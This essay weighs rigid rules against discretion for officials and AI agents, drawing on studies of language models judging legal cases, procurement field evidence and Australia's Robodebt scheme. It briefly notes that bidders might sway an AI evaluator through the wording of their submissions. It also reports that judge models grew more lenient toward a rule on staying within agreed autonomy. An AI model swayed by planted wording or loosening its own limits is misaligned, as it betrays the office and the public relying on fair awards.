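Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the discrimination paper, also argues against leaving decisions to officials on the grounds that people judge the same case differently. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, calls this unwanted variation "noise". They compared the premiums that different underwriters at an insurance company set for the same case. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms remove this variation and may also reduce bias.

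Noise and bias add up in a simple way. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is how far the average judgment is from the right answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around their average. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is four years, and judges give five on average with a standard deviation of two. Their error is 1 + 4 = 5. A machine that always says five years has an error of 1. That is a big improvement, even though every prisoner still serves a year too long.

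*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that language models proposed with the average sentence that judges gave. Every model came closer to the average than the judges themselves did. Because the right sentence is unknown, the study used the judges' average as the benchmark, so the comparison measures noise but not any bias that the judges share.

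*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also finds that people disagree with each other far more than models do on legal questions, even when the model family, settings and prompt vary. But *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that a model could reach a very different conclusion about the meaning of a legal text when the format of the question changed. Whoever writes the question therefore has some discretion over the answer, possibly without knowing it.

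Rigid rules have no noise, since the table sets the same amount, 312 euros, for everybody. Noise is therefore a reason to distrust officials with discretion, but not a reason to prefer an AI agent to a table. To be preferable, the agent must also fit its decisions to the case better than the table does.

Goldsmith and Yang (2024) make a milder proposal in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*. They would leave officials in charge, and they doubt that AI will or should easily displace human decisions. They accept that an office has usually had to give up some accountability to get more discretion, but they think AI could let it have more of both. A caseworker could use software to find the passages of a long regulation that bear on a case, and a supervisor could use it to search decisions for officials who treat similar people differently or issue fines for bad reasons.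 They suggest that strict procedures may have been necessary "in an analog era", when nobody could check so many decisions. Goldsmith has experience of city offices as mayor of Indianapolis and deputy mayor of New York, but the paper illustrates the trade-off with a diagram and does not measure it.

### Language models as judges

Most experiments use legal cases to test whether a model will make exceptions that a fixed table of rules can't. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The four versions varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's portrayal influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent. Law students who took part in the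 same experiment had behaved like the model.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Posner and Saran used the newer GPT-5 for a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They gave it a case that 61 federal judges had decided. A driver had an accident that injured a friend riding in the car, and the court had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant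 relationship to the dispute. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 was right every time and the judges 52 per cent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*

The study counted every departure from the law as an error. The judges look terrible by that measure, since random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. But in the South Dakota versions, some judges may have used the discretion that a standard gave them. GPT-5 did not use it, and in effect treated the standard as another rule.

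So the models followed the law more strictly than people did, at least where the law pointed to an answer. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in an April 2026 lecture, Posner called the AI "a formalist," compared it again to law students, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

A procurement office might well want an evaluator that ignores sad stories, because it is harder to lobby. But the argument for giving agents discretion was that they would correct the 80 claims that the table gets wrong. If an agent dismisses a child's illness because the income ceiling doesn't mention illness, the family is no better off than it was under the table. An office could name hardship as a criterion in its instructions, which may work better than asking for sympathy did with GPT-4o, but these experiments don't test that.

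The strictness may also depend on how many rules a model sees at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested whether models judge a rule the same way when they see it alone and when they see it among many others. Judgments changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9 and 78.9 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and models were more lenient when they saw the full set. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as "Be creative", but models were also more lenient on a rule about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. A real procurement code has many rules, so an evaluator applying all of them may excuse a missing certificate that it would have rejected if tested on that rule alone.

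When the law leaves the answer open, models can disagree widely. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and money can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 also made no errors in the car accident case, but consistency across cases is very weak evidence that an office, or the public, would share a model's view.

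Reasonableness is a better test of how models handle a standard, because courts use it all the time and people have intuitions about it. Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel compared chatbots with people on questions of reasonableness in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. AI judgment may therefore work for some standards, but an office would have to test it on its own standard before relying on it.

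### A person who answers for the decision

Better scores would not satisfy other critics, who hold that discretion is legitimate only when somebody gives reasons for the decision and answers for it. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, argues that governments put this accountability at risk when they quickly replace civil servants with AI. Algorithmic tools work from statistical regularities, so they can mishandle unusual cases. They can also leave it unclear who is responsible, and they weaken a citizen's claim to have an official consider their individual case. Anastasopoulos treats the choice of which decisions to standardise as a constitutional question, and would keep people in control wherever fairness, equity or rights are at stake, with software supporting officials but not replacing them.

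Danielle Citron (2008) had made a related argument about older software in *Technological Due Process*. Programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system while turning regulations into code. No legislature or agency had adopted those rules, and nobody had asked the public about them. A claimant who lost benefits could appeal, but there might be nobody who could say which rule the computer had used. Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision. She also thought offices shouldn't automate decisions that call for a standard rather than a rule.

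A language model can read the regulation itself, so it avoids Colorado's mistake. But it worsens the other problem Citron describes, because the claimant's lawyer can't trace an error to a line of code.

Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three kinds of cases in which Eric Alston and William Lehr think human judgment is necessary. The first are new cases, which arise because technology or society has changed since the legislature wrote the law. In the second, the facts are clear, but the standard doesn't determine which side of the line they fall on. The third require a choice between things that have no common measure, such as money and access to a hospital, when a cheaper bridge repair would close the road there for a month longer. Alston and Lehr say no computation can settle such cases, because the values behind the law are contested and keep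 changing.

A language model will still answer the question about the bridge, and its answer may be as good as the engineer's. Alston and Lehr's argument better supports a claim about authority. If people in the town disagree about what matters, they may accept a decision from somebody they can vote out or take to court, but resent the same decision from software. Posner similarly said that in cases that could go either way, he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

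In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) thinks an AI system is often more like an indifferent caseworker at the counter than a neutral instrument or a policymaker, the comparisons most discussions make. The indifferent type is drawn from Bernardo Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), which describes three ways front-line staff go wrong under pressure: the indifferent process files, the enforcers look for cheats, and the caregivers try to help whoever is in front of them. In a 2018 piece on the book, Zacka says that good public service needs officials who stay alert to several values at once, but the daily work pushes them to specialise in one.

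An office with forty caseworkers usually has some of each type, whereas an office that uses one model applies the same tendencies to every claim. Vredenburgh calls this homogeneity a problem. Sunstein calls something very close to it a success, because he counts it as noise when a strict caseworker and a kind one decide the same claim differently. For Vredenburgh and Zacka, some of that variety keeps an agency attentive to more than one value. It also gives a claimant who has met the strict caseworker some hope of a different decision from another.

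I don't think a formula can settle this, since people have to decide which differences between officials are unwanted before they can measure noise. But the contract experiment shows how much the decision can matter. An agency that switched from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed nearly all its advice at once, whereas forty caseworkers would not all change their minds at the same time.

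Posner says of AI that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Supporters of AI judgment can fairly reply that Kleinberg and colleagues say much the same about people. If neither AI agents nor officials give the reasons that actually produced their decisions, officials have no advantage in giving reasons, but they do have the advantage that a superior can question, overrule or dismiss them.

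### When the reviewer agrees with the machine

Offices often try to satisfy both camps by letting the AI recommend and a person decide. A named person is then responsible for the decision, but whether that person exercises judgment depends on how often they would disagree with the AI.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 528 people to screen CVs of comparable quality for 16 occupations, using simulated AI recommendations whose degree of racial bias the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. Under some conditions, people followed the recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task increased people's selection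 of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13 per cent, which helps but falls well short of removing the bias.

This weakens the case for relying on a person's signature as a safeguard, since reviewers who had been fair on their own became unfair when they had an adviser. They weren't procurement officers or caseworkers, and professionals who have to defend a decision might check more carefully. But heavy caseloads and deadlines might also leave them little time to do so.

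Good writing makes an AI agent's mistakes harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. On average, 72 per cent of their factual content was correct, but less than 40 per cent of their legal reasoning was. The examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are out of date, but the remark is still relevant.

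Judges have already begun to consult AI models. A US appeals judge asked one whether fitting a trampoline into the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this, though the answer didn't decide the case. Some people hope that consulting models will make judging more objective. Pruss and Allen reject this hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman worry about uncritical reliance on AI, which they argue depends partly on how the software presents its answers.

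Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply a similar thought to whole offices. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which nobody takes responsibility, because officials blame the system, which can't itself be held responsible. They argue that AI doesn't have to create ethics sinks, and that any that appear result from bad institutional design. This view is hopeful, and it relies on the design to keep people accountable. An office that keeps a person in charge should be able to say how often that person overrules the machine, and what happens to them when they do.

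### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, but people would disagree a good deal less if they agreed on the facts. The most basic factual question is whether discretion leads to favouritism. Defenders of rules and supporters of AI judgment both need it to, because an office whose officials mostly use their discretion well has little reason to replace their judgment with fixed rules or an AI agent, while Kelman's position is stronger if it does not.

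The case for AI judgment also depends on the agent helping in hard cases. The agent in the example was worth using because it corrected 80 wrong answers, but a model as strict as the ones Posner and Saran tested might correct very few. Those wrong answers mostly hurt claimants, whose losses under rigid rules should also be measured.

An AI agent cannot take a bribe, but bidders and applicants may still be able to sway it through the wording of the documents they submit. It matters at least as much whether insiders can control it. Someone chooses the model and writes its instructions, so an official who can no longer take money to raise a bidder's quality score may be able to take money to change the prompt.

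Finally, people disagree about whether an outsider can audit an agent's decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues would check a decision by rerunning the case, while Citron would ask for the rule behind the decision. A losing bidder who can do neither is worse off than under the lowest-bid rule, where bidders could check the result by comparing two published prices.

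## Whether discretion breeds favouritism: evidence from officials and managers

The field studies in this section examine what procurement officers, colonial ministers, hiring managers and pollution inspectors do with discretion. None of them tested an AI agent, but they are still relevant to whether to give AI agents discretion, because they show how much harm rigid rules prevent and what else might prevent it.

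Bribes are rarely recorded, so researchers look for signs of favouritism, such as an office paying more than its neighbours for the same paper, or a contract going to a firm with a politician on its board. Offices also don't grant discretion at random. An official who wants to help a friend has more reason to seek it than one who doesn't, so if contracts awarded with discretion turn out badly, the cause may be the official rather than the discretion. The better studies address this problem by using a change in the law or an experiment.

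### A threshold in Hungary

In 2011 Hungary's parliament allowed public agencies to skip the open auction when buying goods or services worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). Agencies could instead choose which bidders to invite, as long as they invited at least three. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 contracts from before and after the change. The share awarded by invitation rose from 3.5 per cent to more than half.

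Agencies set the expected value of a contract themselves before they choose a procedure. After the reform, a spike of contracts appeared just under 25 million forints, with a gap just above. Some agencies had evidently made their purchases smaller to avoid an auction. The spike was larger where a firm connected to the governing party took part. Research assistants identified these firms by comparing the names of the owners, managers and board members of the 500 largest suppliers with lists of election candidates, and by searching the news for other ties.

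In a simple comparison around the threshold, contracts awarded by invitation cost 9 per cent more relative to the agency's estimate, and the winning firms were 32 per cent less productive. But this comparison mixes the effect of discretion with the habits of the agencies that wanted it. Szucs separated the two by looking at the contracts still awarded by auction. Agencies keen on discretion could easily avoid auctions for small contracts but not for large ones, so comparing auctions at different contract values shows what sort of agency had avoided them. After this correction, discretion raised prices by 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 12 per cent. Much of the original productivity gap therefore came from differences between the agencies that chose discretion and those that did not.

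Szucs estimated that the best threshold would have been about 6 million forints. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also reports that discretion benefits firms connected to the central government's party.

This is the clearest evidence that discretion in procurement leads to favouritism. However, a political connection isn't proof of a bribe, and the corrected figures depend on a model of how agencies choose. Hungary may also be an unusually bad place to give officials more freedom. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, in *Grand corruption and government change*, estimate that politically favoured companies win 50 to 60 per cent of central government contracting there, against 10 per cent in the United Kingdom. Szucs cites earlier research which found that Czech agencies also adjusted contract values to avoid auctions, and that firms with anonymous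 owners won more of the adjusted contracts.

### When the official has to invite enough bidders

Italy also relaxed its rules, with much less harm. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, studied more than 200,000 auctions for public buildings and roads between 2000 and 2016. They used checks by Italy's domestic intelligence agency, which searched a confidential police database for the owners and managers of the winning firms and flagged anyone the police had investigated for corruption or related crimes. Firms with at least one such person won 17 per cent of the contracts.

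Italian officials could use discretion by negotiating with firms they had invited instead of holding an open auction, or by scoring bids on quality as well as price. Decarolis and colleagues compared contracts awarded by the same authority, so that differences in corruption between authorities wouldn't skew the results. Investigated firms won about as often as in open auctions when officials invited at least the number of firms the law required, but about 2 percentage points more often when officials invited too few. Scoring on quality raised investigated firms' share of wins by a little over 1 percentage point.

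So the freedom to choose bidders was associated with suspected corruption only where competition was also limited. Scoring can also limit competition if officials tailor the criteria. In one case that ended in convictions, officials in Santa Maria Capua Vetere took advice from the firms they favoured when drafting tenders and, for instance, specified a brand of machinery.

Italy's government raised the ceiling for negotiated contracts in steps, to €1 million by 2011, and these contracts grew from 10 per cent of all auctions in 2006 to 60 per cent in 2012. Officials invited enough bidders in 83 per cent of the negotiated contracts. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that investigated firms won only about one extra contract in every 2,000 as a result of the change, while delays fell by 14 per cent. They conclude that the old limits were probably too strict, and say they didn't expect this in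 a country with Italy's reputation.

The Italian results are correlations, and the police database is an imperfect measure of corruption. It includes people whom courts later acquitted or prosecutors never charged. It also flags a firm for the whole period, without showing which of its contracts were corrupt. Investigations usually begin with a complaint from a losing bidder, and a negotiated procedure has fewer losing bidders who might complain, especially if the official avoids inviting firms that tend to do so. Favouritism in negotiated contracts may therefore be detected less often.

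Discretion may have done little harm in Italy partly because the authorities most likely to misuse it had less of it, so results might be worse if every office got the same freedom. Officials whom the police had investigated were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to choose the riskier kinds of auction. Yet authorities that employed such officials used those auctions less than other authorities did. The auctions were also half as common in the south, where corruption has a longer history, as in the north. Decarolis and colleagues think that higher levels of government restrict discretion where they expect abuse, and some southern regions did pass rules to limit it.

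Hungary shows that requiring a minimum number of invitations isn't always enough. Agencies there had to invite at least three firms, and the number of bidders hardly changed at the threshold, but prices still jumped. Competition was thin under either procedure, with an average of 2.25 bidders for contracts awarded by invitation and 2.88 for the rest. An official who picks all three firms can pick two that won't try hard to win. The public's protection probably comes from a serious rival whom the official can't keep out, and the number of bidders is only a rough measure of that.

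### Repeat winners

A firm that keeps winning contracts from the same office may be favoured, or it may do good work. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared Italian public works on either side of a threshold for open auctions. Discretion made it more likely that the same firm would win repeatedly, but the outcomes they could observe didn't get worse and may have improved.

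This fits Kelman's complaint that rigid rules stop officials from using what they know about suppliers. Italian rules did not allow officials to score firms on past performance, so the only practical way to avoid a contractor that had let them down may have been not to invite it to bid.

Even an official who dodges a rule may do so for good reasons. *Procurement with Manipulation* finds that Italian administrations led by appointed officials, but not those led by elected ones, set contract values just below the thresholds to keep their discretion. Their contracts attracted fewer bidders, but the works took less time, delays were shorter, cost overruns were smaller, and the repeat winners were financially safer firms. The spike in contracts just below a threshold would look alike on a graph for Hungary and Italy, so an auditor can't infer favouritism from the spike alone.

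In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) found the same kind of spike in the United States. Federal officers could buy using informal quotations up to $100,000, a limit that rose to $150,000 from the 2011 fiscal year. Above the limit, they needed a formal evaluation plan, a team to score proposals and extensive paperwork, and losing firms could protest. Carril estimates that these requirements cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract. Raising the threshold led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million, which suggests that the paperwork had been discouraging offices from buying at all.

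Contracts under the stricter procedure turned out worse, with more renegotiation, cost overruns, delays and terminations. If most officers were wasteful or corrupt, these contracts should have turned out better. Carril infers from these results that officers who shared their agency's goals led 82 per cent of purchases, and that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000.

Carril didn't measure favouritism directly. The 82 per cent is an estimate from a model, since nobody can observe an officer's motives, and the other 18 per cent includes careless officers as well as corrupt ones. The result is still striking because the median contract received only one offer, so a corrupt officer would have had ample opportunity to favour a supplier. Where most officers want a good deal for their agency, discretion may work tolerably well even with little competition.

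### Who checks the official

A government that distrusts its officials can require approval for each purchase, but the approver may be worse than the buyer. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested this in an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought simple goods such as printing paper and cleaning products. Before a supplier was paid, the officer had to send the paperwork to the Accountant General's office, which could ask for more documents and delay the payment. Officers said incomplete paperwork would hurt their careers more often than overpaying would.

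The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy, one could earn bonuses for getting value for money, one got both and one got neither. Officers with more autonomy got about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and for their other purchases the Accountant General could demand only the documents on a fixed checklist. The bonuses ranged from half a month's salary to two months' salary.

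Autonomy reduced prices by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone reduced them by 3 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. These effects differed greatly between districts. Bandiera and colleagues judged each monitor by the share of purchases it left until the very end of the financial year, since a monitor might delay out of laziness or to extract a bribe before the officer's budget expired. Under prompt monitors, autonomy had no effect on prices, and bonuses reduced them by 6 per cent. Under the slowest monitors, autonomy reduced prices by up to 20 per cent, and bonuses had no effect.

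Bandiera and colleagues explain why with a model in which an officer or a monitor is good if they act in the public interest, and bad if they are corrupt or lazy. One of their graphs uses the following illustrative prices for an item that costs at least 100.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor restrains a bad officer, and saves 10. A bad monitor makes a good officer's purchase 35 dearer, for example by demanding a payment to approve it. Suppose half the officers are bad. Without monitors, the average price is 111.5. With good monitors it falls to 106.5, and with bad ones it rises to 136.5. If a share m of monitors are bad, the average price is

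106.5 + 30m,

which is below 111.5 only if m is less than one sixth. With these numbers, monitoring saves money only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad, even though half the officers are. The exact share depends on the invented prices, but more generally a monitor has to be clearly better than the person it monitors to be worth having.

The Punjab experiment combined discretion with rules. It moved discretion from the monitor to the officer, partly through a rigid rule: a checklist that took away the monitor's freedom to decide which documents to ask for. The officers' cash purchases also remained subject to an audit after the end of the year. VoxDev's *Autonomy* accordingly suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase.

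The goods were also unusually easy to check. A researcher can compare what two offices paid for the same paper, and officers could not easily claim that the more expensive paper was better. The prices of two bridges are harder to compare. The experiment shows that officers didn't use their new freedom mainly to overpay, but because it measured prices and not favours, it doesn't show whether some of them bought from friends at a fair price.

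### Choosing people

Evidence from hiring is less favourable to discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant over a green one had workers who left sooner.

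If managers had mostly overridden the test because they noticed something it missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overrode it because of bias or mistakes. That isn't quite favouritism, since a manager can misjudge a stranger. How long somebody stays is also only one measure of a good hire, though it matters a lot to firms with high turnover.

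Guo Xu (2018) found favouritism more directly in *The Costs of Patronage*, using the records of British colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. For much of that time, the minister in London had discretion over who governed which colony. Governors with social ties to the minister were more likely to get higher-paying colonies. Because ministers changed, the same governor could be connected one year and unconnected the next, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain this. Connected governors granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments.

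A minister in 1900 could appoint an old acquaintance without competition from outsiders and with little risk of being overruled. The case shows what discretion can do when neither competition nor a monitor restrains it, so the result may not hold for all appointments made by judgment.

In Mexico, some new teachers got their posts through a standardised exam, while others got them through a discretionary process in which the teachers' union had a large say. In *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (2019), Ricardo Estrada found that students did better in schools that received teachers hired by exam. The government didn't assign the teachers at random, so the schools may have differed in other ways. The study also tested only the discretion of a committee with its own interests, and a head teacher who had to work with the new teacher might have chosen better.

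All three hiring studies support the more rule-bound method, but they don't support giving an AI agent discretion. An exam ranks applicants by their marks, and the test that Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied used a set formula to assign every applicant a colour.

### Inspectors who know where to look

Discretion did much better in pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat strictly limits industrial emissions, and its regulator decides which plants to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Random assignment protects against favouritism about as strongly as a rule can, because a plant owner can't bribe an official to stay off a list drawn by lottery.

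The extra inspections hardly improved compliance. They found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits, because officials already had some idea which plants were dirtiest. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be worst might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

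That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, and it doesn't rule out that an official sometimes spared a friend's factory. But it estimates how much can be lost under a rule against favouritism. Here, losing the officials' knowledge outweighed any good the lottery did by preventing favours. The officials' information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues think better monitoring of emissions would reduce pollution further.

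### When discretion paid

These results are too mixed to support a general rule about whether discretion breeds favouritism. In Hungary and colonial London, people with discretion favoured their connections. In the United States, Punjab and Gujarat, the public mostly did better when officials had more discretion. In Italy, the result depended on whether officials let enough firms compete.

Three conditions account for most of the difference: competition from firms that the official can't exclude, a monitor who is better than the official or at least can't block purchases for personal gain, and capable staff who mostly want what the public wants. One condition can partly make up for the lack of another. American officers managed with a median of one offer, apparently because most of them were trying to do their job.

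The international survey by Bosio and colleagues also suggests that the effect of discretion depends on how capable the officials are. Strict procurement laws went with better roadworks only where public administration was weak. Officials in countries with capable administrations restricted themselves more than the law required, for instance by publishing more, while practice in countries with weak ones was laxer than the law. Bosio and colleagues conclude that strict laws and capable officials are substitutes. The survey assumed an open tender, so it covers officials' freedom to exclude a bidder but not their freedom to avoid holding a tender.

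The hiring results fit this pattern less well. The managers worked for private firms and had reason to want good staff, but they still did worse when they overrode the test, perhaps because they had less useful knowledge than they thought. The Gujarat officials knew which plants had been dirty before, while a manager who has met an applicant for half an hour may have learned mostly whether they get along. Discretion is worth having only if the decider, however honest, knows something relevant that the rule leaves out.

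### What would change with an AI agent

How far these conditions would hold for an AI agent is a matter of inference.

An agent could make it easier to keep bidding competitive. Offices limit the number of bidders partly because reading bids takes time, and an agent can read fifty proposals with little more effort than five. An office that used one could let any qualified firm bid instead of inviting a few. But this wouldn't help against criteria tailored to a favoured firm, because an agent that follows its instructions would apply them.

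An AI agent has no career to protect, so a slow monitor couldn't frighten it into filling in forms instead of looking for a good price. But the monitor could still delay payment, and suppliers would still raise their prices to compensate. Replacing the officers in Punjab with software might therefore achieve very little if the Accountant General's powers stayed the same. A log of every decision would make an audit after the purchase cheaper, provided an auditor could tell from it why a bid had won.

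An AI agent can know the procurement code better than any officer, but it won't know that a contractor left a site in a mess last winter unless somebody wrote that down and gave it the file. Much of the benefit of discretion in Italy and Gujarat may have come from this kind of knowledge. To get the same benefit from an agent, an office has to keep good records of how its suppliers performed, and the law has to let the agent use them.

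Carril's 82 per cent is an average over thousands of officers. If every office used the same AI model, there would be no different officers to average over, and purchases might all cost 100 or all cost 123, on the scale of the table above.

Officials would also keep some discretion over when to use the agent. Officials in Italy who were investigated chose the kinds of auction that gave them more discretion, and Hungarian agencies made their purchases smaller to stay below the threshold. If an official can decide for each tender whether an agent or the lowest-bid rule picks the winner, they can try both and use the one that favours a friend. To prevent this, someone else would have to decide in advance which tenders go to the agent.

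### A trial that would settle it

A government could test all this by randomly assigning each tender to one of three rules: the lowest valid bid wins, an official chooses the best value, or an AI agent chooses the best value under the same instructions. Under each rule, it could also randomly vary whether any firm may bid or only invited ones, and whether an independent auditor reviews the award afterwards. Researchers would compare prices, delays, defects, and the share of contracts won by firms with ties to the office or the governing party. They would need company ownership records, like those Szucs used, to find these ties.

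Differences in price would be fairly easy to detect, since the Punjab experiment found a 9 per cent effect with 600 officers. Favouritism would take far more contracts. Suppose connected firms win 17 per cent of contracts under the lowest-bid rule, and researchers want to notice a rise of 2 percentage points, about the size of the Italian effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of contracts needed in each group is

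n = 16 × p × (1 – p)/d²,

where p is the starting share and d is the difference to detect. This gives 16 × 0.17 × 0.83/0.02², or about 5,600 contracts per group, before any comparison of open and invited bidding within a group. The city of Rome awarded 3,519 building and road contracts in the 17 years that Decarolis and colleagues studied, so the trial would need a national government or a large group of cities.

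The trial would also have to run for a couple of years. In the first weeks, bidders wouldn't know which bids the agent favoured and officials wouldn't know how to steer it, so almost any agent would appear impartial. If after two years connected firms still won no more often with the agent than under the lowest-bid rule, even with few bidders and no audit, defenders of rigid rules would lose much of their case in procurement. If that held only where many firms could bid and an auditor checked the awards, an agent would need the same protections as a human official.

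## What rigid rules cost benefit claimants, and whether AI judgment would help

The best-documented harm from rigid decision-making is in benefits. A city that overpays for a road can usually absorb the loss, but a family that has to repay a year of benefits may not be able to pay the rent. People who want decision-makers to have more discretion often cite a scandal in Australia and another in the Netherlands. In both, the rule that did the damage was harsher than the law required.

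### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Employers also report earnings to the tax office, but sometimes only as a total for the year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years, and its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details before deciding that there was a debt.

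In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method, later known as Robodebt, as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of how it worked. Software compared the tax office's yearly income figure for a person with the earnings the person had reported. If they differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. Some people didn't reply, and others confirmed the yearly figure, which was correct, without knowing what the department would do with it. In either case the system spread the income evenly over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit on that basis. The department then demanded repayment of anything it had paid above that amount, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

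Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$400. A student works from July to December for A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then gives up the job to study, earns nothing from January to June and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole tax year, which has 26 fortnights, so her average income is A$1,000. At that income, her benefit would have been

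500 – 0.5 × (1,000 – 400) = A$200.

The system therefore calculates that she received A$300 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It assigns her a debt of A$3,900 and a penalty of A$390, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who claims all year. On the same earnings, the correct benefit would be nothing in the 13 working fortnights and A$500 in each of the others, or A$6,500 in total. Averaging gives 26 payments of A$200, or A$5,200, so the person appears to owe A$1,300. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

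In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week, the same number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

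The government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. By the time a court approved a further settlement in June 2026, the Robodebt scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### What the officer could not use

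Deanna Amato's case shows the part people played in these decisions. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in her court case, sets out the events almost hour by hour. Amato earned A$24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 tax year and received a student payment towards the end of that year. The department divided her earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure instead of the earnings she had reported, and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty.

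On 27 February 2018, an officer ran the tax figures, and about three minutes later an officer phoned Amato and left a message. A second call the next morning also went unanswered, and less than an hour later a compliance officer decided that she owed the money. Her file contained the earnings she had reported each fortnight, but the department forbade officers to use them without verifying them in a conversation with her. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's similar complaint from 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

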